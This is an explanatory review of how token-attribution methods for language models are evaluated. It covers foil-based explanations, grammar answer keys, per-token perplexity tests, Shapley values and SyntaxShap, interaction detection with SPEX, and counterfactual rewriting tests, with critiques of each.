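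The user study gives weaker support. The ten students each judged 40 sentences for each of ten pairs of easily confused words, making 4,000 guesses in total about which word GPT-2 had preferred. The researchers chose the sentences so that GPT-2 was wrong in half of them. Foils raised the students' accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.050, right at the usual limit for statistical significance). When GPT-2 was wrong, the students were right about half the time under every condition, as they would be by guessing.

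Yin and Neubig also used foils without an answer key. They grouped foils by the explanations each foil produced. When the target was "he", female pronouns fell into the same group, because ruling them out required similar evidence. In a sentence about calculations in general relativity, the word "relativity" was important for choosing "black" over other colours, presumably because of black holes, though no rule of grammar would have marked that word in advance.

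### Tracing contributions through the layers

In a follow-up, *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) reused the answer key to test a different kind of attribution. They calculated how much each word adds to the difference between the target's logit and the foil's as the text passes through a transformer's layers.

After a few layers, the vector at each position contains information from several words, so ALTI-Logit estimates the mixture and divides the credit accordingly. In the paper's example, the vectors at two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of the next word. The word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so its credit is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

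Ferrando and colleagues left out two of Yin and Neubig's sentence types. In "Many people have/has hidden away", for example, both "many" and "people" show that the verb should be plural, but only "people" is correct in the answer key. Ferrando and colleagues added agreement sentences from Linzen and colleagues, in which the subject can be far from the verb, and sentences such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", where the answer is "Evelyn". The table shows mean reciprocal ranks for the small version of GPT-2, with a foil in every case.

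| Sentences | Average distance in words | Random | Gradient norm | Erasure | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "herself" or "himself" | 3.2 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Verb after a phrase like "a sketch of lights" | 3.9 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Linzen's sentences, most distant set | 16.4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| "Lee gave a grape to" | 14.9 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| "respected by some waitresses" | 3.3 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
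| "Even these trucks have often" | 3.2 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

ALTI-Logit did best on agreement between distant words, where one would expect tracking the mixture to matter. Ferrando and colleagues say that it and a simpler variant agreed with the key more consistently than the gradient and erasure methods. That is true on average but not in the last two rows, and in the last one ALTI-Logit did worse than random. They recommend using the method for debugging alongside other methods, and warn against treating it as a definitive explanation.

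### Does a foil always help?

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, found almost no difference between plain and target-foil explanations. They trained versions of GPT-2 and two other models to classify texts. For classifying reviews as positive or negative, the agreement between the two kinds of explanation was 0.99, where 1 is perfect. They suggest that with only two labels, a plain explanation may already be a comparison between them.

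This fits Yin and Neubig's argument that foils are useful because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. But the difference stayed small when the models chose among five medical occupations, so a few more labels weren't enough to widen it. Eberle and colleagues also asked people to mark the words that showed someone was, for example, a surgeon. They marked about eight words when asked for reasons in general, and about four when asked why the person was a surgeon and not a physician. Both kinds of model explanation matched the human answers about equally well.

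Their comparison with people measures how sensible the explanations look, so it doesn't tell us which kind is more faithful, but it does show that using a foil doesn't always help.

More recent work has moved from designed pairs to mistakes that models make in practice, where usually no grammar rule gives the answer. Tan and colleagues had four language models propose the first token at which a response went wrong, and people checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. This identifies the target token, but no one knows beforehand which words in the prompt should score high, so there is no answer key like Yin and Neubig's.

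### The key records what people expect

The main objection to using grammar as an answer key is that it shows which words a model should use, which may not be the ones it did use. Jacovi and Goldberg say that tests of faithfulness shouldn't rely on correct answers supplied by people. An explanation method has to work on wrong predictions as well as right ones, and when a prediction is wrong, the model may have used the wrong words. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that if a model works in an implausible way, a faithful explanation of it will look implausible too, and this kind of test will give it a lower score.

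Suppose a model always prefers "herself" after "can't help", whoever the subject is. For "Katherine can't help herself", a faithful explanation would give "Katherine" a score near zero, which would be wrong according to the answer key.

In a February 2026 talk, Giovanni Cinà, a co-author of Prins et al., used the term "confirmation bias" for people's tendency to believe explanations that match what they already think.

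The objection is weak for the "Katherine" sentences. GPT-2 gets nearly all of them right, and the name is the only word that indicates gender. A model can't be right about both women's and men's names without using the name in some way. So an explanation of why GPT-2 prefers "herself" to "himself" is probably wrong if it leaves out "Katherine", and this conclusion doesn't require assuming that the model processes sentences the way a linguist would.

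The objection to this answer key is much stronger where the sentence contains several clues, as in "Many people have". It is also strong for "Even these trucks have often/ever slowed". "Ever" normally needs a negation or a word like "only" before it, which this sentence lacks. Yin and Neubig's rule marks "Even" as the deciding word. But removing "Even" leaves "These trucks have ever slowed", which is just as bad, so an erasure score near zero for "Even" would be correct and the key would count it as an error. Replacing "Even" with "Only" does make "ever" acceptable, so whether "Even" is the deciding word depends on what replaces it.

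### Measuring surprise directly

Prins and colleagues tried to avoid both attribution methods and confirmation bias by measuring where a model is surprised. The perplexity of a token is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it:

perplexity = 1 ÷ p(token | earlier tokens)

A token with probability 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one with probability 0.01 has a perplexity of 100. Researchers more often report one perplexity for a whole text, based on the average log-probability of its tokens, but this can hide important errors. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a model can make a confident mistake on a text while its average log-perplexity is arbitrarily close to zero. Measuring the perplexity of each token separately keeps the average from hiding such errors.

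Each test used two prompts. One labelled both sentences of a pair correctly, for example by introducing "Katherine can't help herself" as grammatical and "Katherine can't help himself" as ungrammatical. In the other, the sentences changed places but the labels didn't, so both labels were wrong. Prins and colleagues reasoned that a model that understands the distinction should be more surprised by the deciding words ("herself" and "himself") in the wrongly labelled prompt. They ran this on four open models with five sets of pairs:

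| Task | Pairs | Example of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gender agreement, from BLiMP | 1,000 | herself / himself |
| Living and non-living nouns, from BLiMP | 1,000 | waitresses / picture |
| Ambiguity | 2,097 | the tree … it / the trees … them |
| Stereotypes | 1,286 | the poor / the rich |
| Invented words | 250 | one real word, "day", among invented ones |

They matched each token with the same token in the other prompt and took the absolute difference in perplexity. They summarised the result with two scores. The plain proportion is the sum of the differences on the deciding words divided by the sum over all tokens. To get the normalised proportion, they divided each token's difference by the total, averaged these shares over the deciding words, and subtracted the median share of all the tokens.

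The numbers below are invented, and each label and each "Katherine can't help" counts as one token to keep the table short.

| Token | Perplexity, correct labels | Perplexity, wrong labels | Difference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label "grammatical" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 |
| "Katherine can't help" (before "herself") | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.11 |
| "herself" | 2 | 20 | 18 | 0.25 |
| Label "ungrammatical" | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.03 |
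| "Katherine can't help" (before "himself") | 2 | 10 | 8 | 0.11 |
| "himself" | 4 | 40 | 36 | 0.50 |

The differences add up to 72, of which 54 fall on "herself" and "himself", so the plain proportion is 75%. The average share of these two words is 0.375 and the median share is 0.11, so the normalised proportion is about 0.26.

The deciding words explained at most about half of the difference on the BLiMP and stereotype tasks, but sometimes all of it on the ambiguity task. A model's accuracy on a task did not track this proportion. Prins and colleagues infer that the models use other cues, and conclude that benchmarks make them look more competent than they are. In a talk, Cinà is milder on one point, noting that the deciding words were still the most influential group and that the two models discussed, Mistral and Gemma, seem to be influenced by the right parts of the text.

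### What "half" means

How to interpret the figure of one half depends on which of the two scores it refers to. Suppose a pair has two deciding words and the whole difference falls on them. Their shares add up to 1, so their average is 0.5. The median share is 0 because all the other tokens have none. The normalised proportion is then 0.5, the highest it can be for such a pair.

The BLiMP and stereotype pairs all have at least two deciding words. If the reported maximum of about 0.5 is a normalised proportion, it is the highest score these pairs can reach, and in the best cases the deciding words explained everything. Prins and colleagues do use the normalised proportion for the task with invented words, and give 1.0 as its theoretical maximum. That maximum is correct for a single deciding word, so an ambiguity pair with only one could also reach it, but pairs with two cannot.

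If the figure refers to the plain proportion, half or more of the difference fell on other tokens. But the score reached only about 0.6 even on the task with invented words, which Prins and colleagues included as a check on the method because the only meaningful difference is one real word. They suggest that invented words have very low and unstable probabilities, so a small change in context can change those probabilities a lot. Since the score fell well short of its maximum even where the answer was obvious, a score below the maximum on other tasks doesn't show much.

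Using perplexity instead of its logarithm makes this worse. When a token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, its perplexity rises by 18. When another's falls from 0.001 to 0.0005, its perplexity rises by 1,000, although the probability has only halved. Prins and colleagues chose perplexity because they expected the wrong deciding words to be extremely unlikely and didn't want a logarithm to flatten the peaks. But any rare word elsewhere in the prompt can also produce a peak.

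### Why other words should change too

Some of the difference probably comes from sentence order. Each sentence comes first in one prompt and second in the other. When it comes second, the model has just read nearly the same words and can predict most of them by copying. This is why "Katherine can't help" has a perplexity of 10 in first place and 2 in second in the invented table. Without that effect, the plain proportion would be 54 ÷ 56, or 96%. A control with pairs of equally grammatical sentences would show how much of the difference comes from order alone.

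Changing a marked word can rightly affect the probabilities of later words. In a stereotype pair, one sentence says that the poor don't know how to handle "the money they do have", and the other says the same of the rich. The phrase suits people who have little money, so a model that accounts for the change from "poor" to "rich" should give "do" a lower probability in the sentence about the rich. Part of the difference between the sentences then appears at "do" rather than at the marked words.

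In "Katherine can't help himself", the improbable word is "himself", but the word that makes it wrong is "Katherine". A low probability for "himself" doesn't show which earlier word caused it. A model that gave "himself" a low probability after "can't help" for every subject would produce the same result as one that used the name. So even a score of 100% wouldn't show that the model used the right cue.

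Changing only the name tests more directly whether a model uses it to choose the pronoun. Suppose that after "Katherine can't help", the model gives "herself" a probability of 0.30 and "himself" 0.01, a natural log ratio of 3.40. If replacing "Katherine" with "Kevin" swaps the two probabilities, the log ratio becomes −3.40, and the effect of the name is the difference, 6.80. If the model simply prefers "herself" after "can't help", the ratio will hardly change.

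The same check could improve Yin and Neubig's answer key. For example, it would help explain why target-foil erasure did worse than random on GPT-2 in the "this mouse" case. If replacing "this" with "these" makes GPT-2 switch from "mouse" to "mice", then GPT-2 uses "this" and the attribution method missed it.

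## Removing words in groups that follow the grammar

Swapping "Katherine" for "Kevin" is a good test because a single word indicates the gender. When a prediction depends on several words, changing or removing them one at a time can mislead in two opposite ways.

Two words may duplicate each other, as "both" and "keys" do in signalling a plural, so removing either one alone changes little and each scores close to zero. Other words may have their effect only in combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Removing "never" turns the praise into criticism, and removing "fails" leaves little praise, so each word gets credit for nearly the whole effect. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives a numerical example of the same problem. If the output is 1 when two words are both present and 0 otherwise, each word scores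 1, so the scores add up to 2 even though removing both words changes the output by only 1.

### Averaging over every subset

A popular remedy comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a payoff fairly among cooperating players. For text, the players are the words, and the payoff v(S) is the model's output when it can read only the words in the subset S. The Shapley value of word i in a text of n words is:

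φᵢ = sum over every S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of words in S. The first bracket weights the second, which is the change in output when word i joins S. *MeClear* (2026) explains the weight by counting the orders in which the words could be added one by one. There are n! such orders, and in |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! of them exactly the words in S come before word i. The Shapley value is therefore the word's average effect over all orders.

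Suppose that either word of "Both keys" is enough to make the model predict "are". Then "keys" has an effect of 1 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is ½. In "never fails", where both words are needed, each has an effect of 0 when it is added first and 1 when it is added second, so its value is also ½. The scores now add up to 1 in both cases, but because they are the same, Shapley values can't show whether either word is enough or both are needed.

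Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with four properties, known as the Shapley axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the output for the full text minus the output for an empty one.
- Symmetry: two words that make the same difference to every subset get the same score.
- Nullity: a word that never changes the output scores zero.
- Additivity: if two models' outputs are added together, a word's score is the sum of its scores for each model.

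### The cost of testing subsets

A text of n words has 2ⁿ subsets, and the exact calculation requires running the model on each one. That takes 32 runs for five words, 32,768 for fifteen and more than a million for twenty.

Most software therefore estimates the Shapley values. SHAP, a family of methods that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, includes KernelSHAP, which treats the problem as a regression. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains that KernelSHAP samples subsets of the words and fits one score per word, so that the scores of the words present add up as closely as possible to the model's output. LIME works in much the same way, but KernelSHAP weights the subsets so that fitting the scores to all of them gives exactly the Shapley values. Its weights favour very small and very large subsets, where the effect of a single word is easiest to see.

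Sampling makes the scores depend partly on chance. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that sampled Shapley scores for text classifiers are highly sensitive to the random seed, the number that determines which subsets the program draws.

### How SyntaxShap chooses its subsets

Another way to save work is to test only some subsets of the words, chosen according to the sentence's grammar. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) does this for the next word predicted by an autoregressive model. It first runs a parser, a program that identifies the grammatical relations in a sentence and arranges the words in a dependency tree. The main verb is usually at the top, the words that depend directly on it are one level down, and so on.

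"The keys open the cabinet ___", where the next word might be "doors", has a tree with one, two and two words per level:

- Level 1: "open"
- Level 2: "keys" and "cabinet"
- Level 3: "The" and "the"

A subset may contain words from a given level only if it contains every word from the levels above, so "keys open" is allowed but "keys" alone is not. To score a word, SyntaxShap takes each allowed subset that lacks the word and has nothing from lower levels, adds the word, and records the change in the probability of "doors". The score is the plain average of these changes. A weighted version divides the score by the word's level, on the assumption that words higher in the tree matter more.

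For the second "the" there are six such subsets:

| Words kept | After adding the second "the" |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | the |
| open | open the |
| keys open | keys open the |
| open cabinet | open the cabinet |
| keys open cabinet | keys open the cabinet |
| The keys open cabinet | The keys open the cabinet |

The exact Shapley value would need 16, since the four other words have 2⁴ subsets. In general, if n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of words on each level, a word on level l needs

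N = 1 + (2^n₁ − 1) + … + (2^nₗ₋₁ − 1) + (2^(nₗ − 1) − 1)

subsets. For the bottom level here, this is 1 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 6. If the program stores its results, scoring the whole sentence takes 18 model runs instead of 32.

The reduction in subsets depends on the shape of the tree. With 15 words arranged in levels of one, two, four and eight, a word at the bottom needs 147 subsets instead of 16,384. But if 14 words depend directly on one verb, each of them still needs 8,193. Amara and colleagues left out sentences of more than 15 tokens because of the computation required.

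SyntaxShap is defined by levels, and a level can contain words from different phrases. In the example, the two articles are on the same level although they belong to different nouns, and each word gets its own score. Some later descriptions suggest instead that SyntaxShap keeps phrases together. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), for example, describes it as scoring "descending order" as a single unit.

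### What the shortcut gives up

SyntaxShap does not satisfy efficiency, which means its scores do not add up to the change in the output. This must be because it restricts which subsets it uses and gives each one equal weight. Amara and colleagues attribute it to the non-linearity of language models, but exact Shapley values add up for any model, even a non-linear one.

According to the paper's appendix, symmetry holds only between words on the same level. The two-word examples show how much this can matter, since "keys" is above "both" in the tree and "fails" is above "never".

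| Text | Removing one word at a time | Shapley value | SyntaxShap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both keys" (either word is enough) | keys 0, both 0 | keys ½, both ½ | keys 1, both ½ |
| "never fails" (both words are needed) | fails 1, never 1 | fails ½, never ½ | fails 0, never ½ |

SyntaxShap tests the top word of the tree only by adding it to an empty text. "Keys" therefore gets full credit for an effect that "both" could also have produced, while "fails" gets no credit for an effect that could not have happened without it. In each pair, the two words have the same effect on the model's output, so the difference between their scores comes entirely from the tree.

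This weakness is serious for a sentence's main verb. The verb's score measures what it contributes when it is the model's only input, which may have little to do with what it contributes to the full sentence.

### Results on Mistral 7B and GPT-2

Amara and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They took the sentences from a set of negated and non-negated statements, a collection of general facts called Generics, and a collection of short stories.

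The main measure, div@10, uses the ten tokens that the model rates most likely to come next. The researchers remove the lower-scoring half of the words and measure how much total probability those ten tokens lose. A lower number is better because it means the remaining words preserve more of the prediction.

| Method | Mistral, negation | Mistral, Generics | GPT-2, negation | GPT-2, Generics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
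| Random scores | 0.574 | 0.711 | 0.501 | 0.572 |
| LIME | 0.577 | 0.689 | 0.555 | 0.590 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.594 | 0.760 | 0.239 | 0.257 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.684 | 0.786 | 0.251 | 0.283 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.499 | 0.638 | 0.273 | 0.350 |
| SyntaxShap, weighted | 0.449 | 0.674 | 0.259 | 0.429 |

On Mistral, both versions of SyntaxShap beat every other method. On GPT-2, plain removal beat both versions, narrowly on the negation sentences and by a wide margin on Generics. Amara and colleagues respond that plain removal doesn't account for the links between words, but this doesn't explain why plain removal kept the better words.

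Strangely, plain removal and sampled Shapley values did very well on GPT-2 but worse than random scores on Mistral. The code for both methods came from a software library called Captum, which may have removed tokens in a way that suited Mistral badly. If so, part of SyntaxShap's lead on Mistral would be due to how missing tokens were handled rather than to its use of grammar.

The test also can't show how much SyntaxShap's rankings depend on the model. The negation sentences average between five and six tokens, so keeping half the tokens means keeping about three. A verb, its subject and "not" would be a sensible choice for almost any model, and the weighted version favours words near the top of the tree whatever the model does. A fairer comparison would include a method that ranks words by their level in the tree and never runs the model. If that method scored close to 0.449, the parser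 would account for the result.

### The negation pairs

Amara and colleagues also used 267 pairs of sentences with and without a negation to see whether the explanations change when the prediction does. For 90 pairs, Mistral's most likely next token was the same in both sentences. For example, Mistral continued both "A mom is a" and "A mom is not a" with "super". In other pairs the prediction changed. For example, Mistral continued "A person has" with "died" and "A person has no" with "right".

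For each pair of sentences, the researchers ranked the words by score, left out the negation so that the two lists had the same length, and measured how similar the rankings were. A good method should give similar rankings when the model's prediction stays the same and less similar ones when it changes. The difference in similarity between these two groups of pairs was larger for SyntaxShap than for LIME, plain removal and the other Shapley methods.

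Sharing a top token is a rough test of whether two predictions are alike. The probability of "super" could have fallen from 0.30 to 0.10 when "not" appeared, and the pair would still count as unchanged. Comparing the probabilities would have been more informative, as the same researchers' design rules from that year would suggest. The comparison also leaves out the negation, so it does not test the score of "not" itself.

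A further test did look at that score, using 22 negated sentences where Mistral's continuation seemed to ignore the negation, as in "A father is not a father". The researchers therefore expected "not" to score low, but both versions of SyntaxShap ranked the negation as the most important word in more than 80% of these cases. They interpret this as a mismatch between how Mistral works and how people expect it to work.

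But a model can respond strongly to "not" without responding correctly. The phrase "A father is not a father" could easily begin a sentence such as "A father is not a father until he has held his child", so "not" may have made the second "father" more likely. In that case the high score would be right, despite the expectation of a low one. The score could also come from the method, since "not" usually attaches directly to the verb, near the top of the tree. Comparing the probability of "father" after "A father is not a" and after "A father is a" would help decide between these explanations.

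### Choosing words by grammar and testing grammar

SyntaxShap uses grammar to choose which words to remove, but each removal still changes meaning and grammar together, as any deletion does. Its scores therefore don't measure how much syntax matters to the model.

Replacing "The keys open the cabinet" with "The key opens the cabinet" is a controlled change of grammar. SyntaxShap never makes such a change, because it only tests texts made up of words from the original.

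The method's subsets are also mostly broken sentences. "Keys open cabinet" reads like a headline, and the text for scoring the main verb is just "open". Some subsets are fluent but have a different structure from the full sentence. To score the first "The", the method compares "open cabinet" with "The open cabinet", where "open" is an adjective instead of a verb, so the parse tree of the full sentence no longer fits.

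The software sets the attention to a removed token to zero, so no other token can use information from it. Amara and colleagues also tried replacing the removed tokens with random ones when they evaluated the explanations. This made little difference for Mistral and gave slightly worse results for GPT-2. The methods ranked in the same order, but random tokens also produce strange text, so the check doesn't show that strange text left the results unaffected.

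### Finding out which words work together

SyntaxShap takes the parser's word for how the sentence fits together. It is also possible to look for groups of words in the model's own behaviour. Write x = 1 if the model can read the first of two words and 0 if it can't, and y for the second. The two earlier examples then become:

"Both keys": output = x + y − xy

"never fails": output = xy

The last term is the interaction, the part of the output that can't be attributed to either word alone. It is −1 when the words duplicate each other and +1 when the output requires both. Shapley values don't distinguish these two cases.

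Testing groups of words is difficult because there are so many possible groups. According to Kang and colleagues, earlier methods for measuring interactions could handle only about 20 words or other inputs. Their own method, SPEX, can handle about 1,000 because only a small number of groups have much effect. It hides chosen sets of words and uses techniques from error-correcting codes to work out which groups caused the changes in the model's output. In the film review, SPEX found an interaction between "never" and "fails". Methods that score single words gave each a positive score, which might mislead a reader into thinking that the model treats "fails" as positive on its own.

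SPEX still needs about 20,000 model runs to find groups of up to five among 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this roughly tenfold because the program can build large groups from small ones. When a group of words had one of the largest effects, the smaller groups formed by leaving out one word usually did too (more than 80% of the time in two tasks).

Accounting for interactions between words improved predictions of how a model responds to text with random words hidden. ProxySPEX predicted these responses 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a regression that gives each word a single score. Butler and colleagues also cite earlier results in which SHAP scores predicted the outputs worse than guessing the average every time. However, these tests hide about half of the words, so they measure how the model handles heavily damaged text. A method could do well on them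 and still poorly describe the model's response to a normal sentence.

### Shapley values on recent models

Researchers still use Shapley values widely in 2025 and 2026, often for units larger than a word, which reduces the number of subsets. *BottleHumor* (2025) scores the sentences of a prompt, and *MeClear* scores the stored memories of an AI agent. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* divides the credit for an answer between the question's tokens and the image's parts to test whether the model relies on the image at all.

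Another shortcut is to use a simpler model. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts by looking up similar examples, because its exact Shapley values are quick to compute. The method improved the attribution of answers to their sources by 11% to 23% on two benchmarks. But the values describe the simpler model, so matching an answer to its source doesn't guarantee a faithful account of the language model.

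Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* notes that some closed models, including GPT-5 and Claude, don't provide token probabilities. It estimates that computing Shapley values for a single predicted token takes a couple of hundred model calls or more.

Naudot and colleagues instead compared whole answers. They gave GPT-4.1 mini a list of symptoms, asked for a likely disease, left out different subsets of symptoms, and measured how similar each new answer was to the original one. Because the model picks its words partly at random, the same subset can produce two different answers. The calculation adds each subset's value once and subtracts it once. When the two values come from different answers, they no longer cancel, so the scores lose efficiency.

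Storing one answer per subset restores it, but makes the model look more predictable than it is. Testing subsets only within a window of three neighbouring symptoms avoids an exponential number of tests, but the method then no longer satisfies efficiency or symmetry. Reading the probabilities directly from an open model avoids the randomness.

### What a score can't tell you

Even an exact Shapley value may not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output for the actual input minus the average output for some baseline, such as a blank input. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate contributions from each input feature, every feature gets the score that its own contribution would get alone. SHAP has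 both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the actual input.

The theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and wants to know how the model would respond to a change in one input. Suppose the question is whether the output would rise or fall. Write sensitivity for the share of rising cases that the user identifies correctly, and specificity for the share of falling ones. In the worst case:

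sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also gives a sum of 1, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

To see why, consider a model with a single input whose output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input. Completeness requires a score of 1, whether the output is still rising at the actual input or peaked earlier and is now falling. The proof extends this to many inputs by choosing any behaviour near the actual input, then adjusting the model further away to produce any desired score.

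The theorem assumes that the models are flexible enough for such adjustments, as neural networks are. The scores may still be useful for a particular trained model, which need not be the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five sets of tabular data and three sets of images, but none on text. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

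They recommend stating the question precisely and then testing the model directly on changed inputs. This can take many runs. Checking whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs for a 90% chance of detecting a response, given a limit on how sharply the output can change. Testing words often takes far fewer, since a swap such as "keys" for "key" needs only two runs.

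The theorem doesn't cover SyntaxShap, which isn't complete because it lacks efficiency. That doesn't make it a bad method. Nguyen found that integrated gradients is far from complete on OLMoE, because the model switches between different sub-networks along the path, yet its token rankings beat random ones for 91% of the predictions in a deletion test. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that completeness is too restrictive and keeps only linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives up both properties and trains a ranking of a model's internal parts directly on the task the researcher cares about, which is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues asked for.

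Although the theorem doesn't cover SyntaxShap, its scores still don't show how a model responds to changes of wording, because they come only from the model's outputs for parts of the original text. Suppose two models give the same outputs for every part of "The keys to the cabinet", but after "The key to the cabinet" one switches to "is" and the other keeps "are". SyntaxShap, like any other method that only removes words, gives both models identical scores. Such scores can suggest which words are worth changing, but testing a change requires putting a different word in the text and running the model again.

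## Replacing words with fluent text instead of deleting them

A person can find fitting replacements for a few sentences, as with "keys" and "key", but a test on hundreds of film reviews requires a program. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, used a second language model for this. An attribution method picks the most important tokens in a text, and the second model rewrites only those in an attempt to reverse the tested model's prediction. They judge the attribution method that needs the fewest rewrites to be the most faithful. Unlike retraining, this leaves the tested model unchanged.

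### How the test works

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh first trained three rewriters, from GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and two sizes of Pythia (1.4 and 2.8 billion). They took labelled texts, such as "a clear sense of purpose" with the label "positive", masked between 5% and 50% of the tokens at random, and trained each model to write out the full text from the remaining words and the label. A rewriter trained this way can then be given the opposite label.

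The model being explained was Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google. One version was fine-tuned for each task, and the other was instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow instructions in general, with no training on these tasks. The tasks were to label short film-review excerpts (SST-2) and full reviews (IMDB) as positive or negative, and to sort news items into four topics (AG-News). The test of each text goes as follows:

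1. Gemma labels the text. The label with the second-highest logit becomes the foil.
2. An attribution method scores every token by how much it favours the chosen label over the foil.
3. The program masks the top 10% of tokens and passes the text to the rewriter with the foil as the label.
4. Gemma labels the rewritten text. If the label has changed, the program records 10%. If not, it masks 20% and tries again, and so on up to 50%.

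A text whose label never changes counts as 50%. If three texts change at 10%, at 30% and never, the average is 30%.

### Measuring how unnatural a text is

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used Gemma's own probabilities to check that the rewritten texts were normal. They computed the negative log-likelihood of 200 original texts from each dataset. This is the log-probability with the sign reversed, so it is higher for less likely texts. They set the limit at the 99th percentile and counted any altered text above it as out-of-distribution. About 1% of the originals are also above the limit because of how it was set.

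They compared the rewriters with four simpler ways of removing a word: deleting it, replacing it with a marker for unknown words, replacing it with a mask marker, and leaving it in place while blocking the model's attention to it. The table gives the percentage of altered SST-2 texts above the limit, as a range across six attribution methods because each method picks different words to alter.

| Replacement | Instruction-tuned Gemma | Fine-tuned Gemma |
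|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with either Pythia model | 0.7–2.6 | 0.4–1.4 |
| Rewriting with GPT-J | 5.2–10.9 | 0.4–2.4 |
| Deletion | 19.9–83.8 | 0.3–2.3 |
| Blocked attention | 62.6–80.9 | 0–0.1 |
| Mask marker | 93.3–99.5 | 0–0.5 |
| Unknown-word marker | 97.3–100 | 0.6–3.4 |

Under the instruction-tuned model, the Pythia rewrites were about as likely as real reviews, but nearly every text with markers was less likely than almost all of the real reviews. Blocking attention also did badly, even though it leaves the text intact. The SyntaxShap software removes tokens by blocking attention.

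The wide range for deletion is a problem for any test that compares attribution methods by deleting words. Deleting the words picked by gradient norm put about 20% of texts above the limit, while deleting those picked by gradient × input put 84% above it. A method could therefore look faithful just because deleting the words it picks damages the text more than deleting the words other methods pick.

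The limit is rough because, with 200 originals, it depends on the two or three strangest texts in the sample. One odd review could move it noticeably.

### Why the fine-tuned model seemed unaffected

Hardly any text counted as unnatural for the fine-tuned model, whatever the replacement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain this by citing Chen and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a model for one task weakens the general language knowledge needed to detect an odd style. The model learns to give confident labels and becomes less sensitive to everything else. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuned models are more resilient to damaged input.

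The figures could also mean that the measure stopped working. With gradient norm, 0.0% of the texts with mask markers were above the limit, compared with about 1% of the real reviews, even though markers had replaced up to half the tokens in the masked texts. It seems likely that the fine-tuned model could no longer distinguish the two, which wouldn't make its labels for the damaged texts any more trustworthy.

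Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also ranked the attribution methods with each of the seven kinds of replacement and compared the rankings. All seven rankings agreed well for the fine-tuned model, but only those from the three rewriters agreed with one another for the instruction-tuned model. The choice of replacement therefore mattered much less for the fine-tuned model, which is some separate evidence that it is resilient to damaged text. The agreement between the rewriters is weaker evidence that their ranking is right, because all three were trained on the same task with the same kind of examples and may share the same biases.

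### Which attribution methods did best

The table shows the average percentage of tokens that had to be masked, with the smaller Pythia model as the rewriter. Lower is better.

| Attribution method | Fine-tuned, SST-2 | Fine-tuned, AG-News | Instruction-tuned, SST-2 | Instruction-tuned, AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 46.6 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 45.0 |
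| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 45.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 46.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 45.7 |
| Random choice | 44.6 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 44.9 |

On the fine-tuned model and SST-2, the simple methods clearly beat random choice. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients did not, although both require more computation. Integrated gradients may have done poorly because it averaged only five gradients per text. On the instruction-tuned model, the margins shrank to a few points, and on AG-News no method consistently beat random choice.

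Because of the cap at 50%, these averages are mostly a measure of how often the label changed at all. On the fine-tuned model and SST-2, it changed for 67.5% of texts with gradient norm and for 22.5% with random choice. If we take out the texts that counted as 50% because they never changed, the rest needed about 25.6% of their tokens masked with gradient norm and 26.0% with random choice. Gradient norm made many more reversals possible, but the reversals themselves took about as many rewrites. (The texts that change even with random words are probably the easy ones, so the two groups aren't quite comparable.)

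Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh say that the two measures are strongly correlated, but the measures sometimes disagree. On IMDB, with the instruction-tuned model and the GPT-J rewriter, gradient norm had a better (lower) average than random choice, 44.0% against 45.8%, but it changed the label of fewer reviews, 44.0% against 55.5%.

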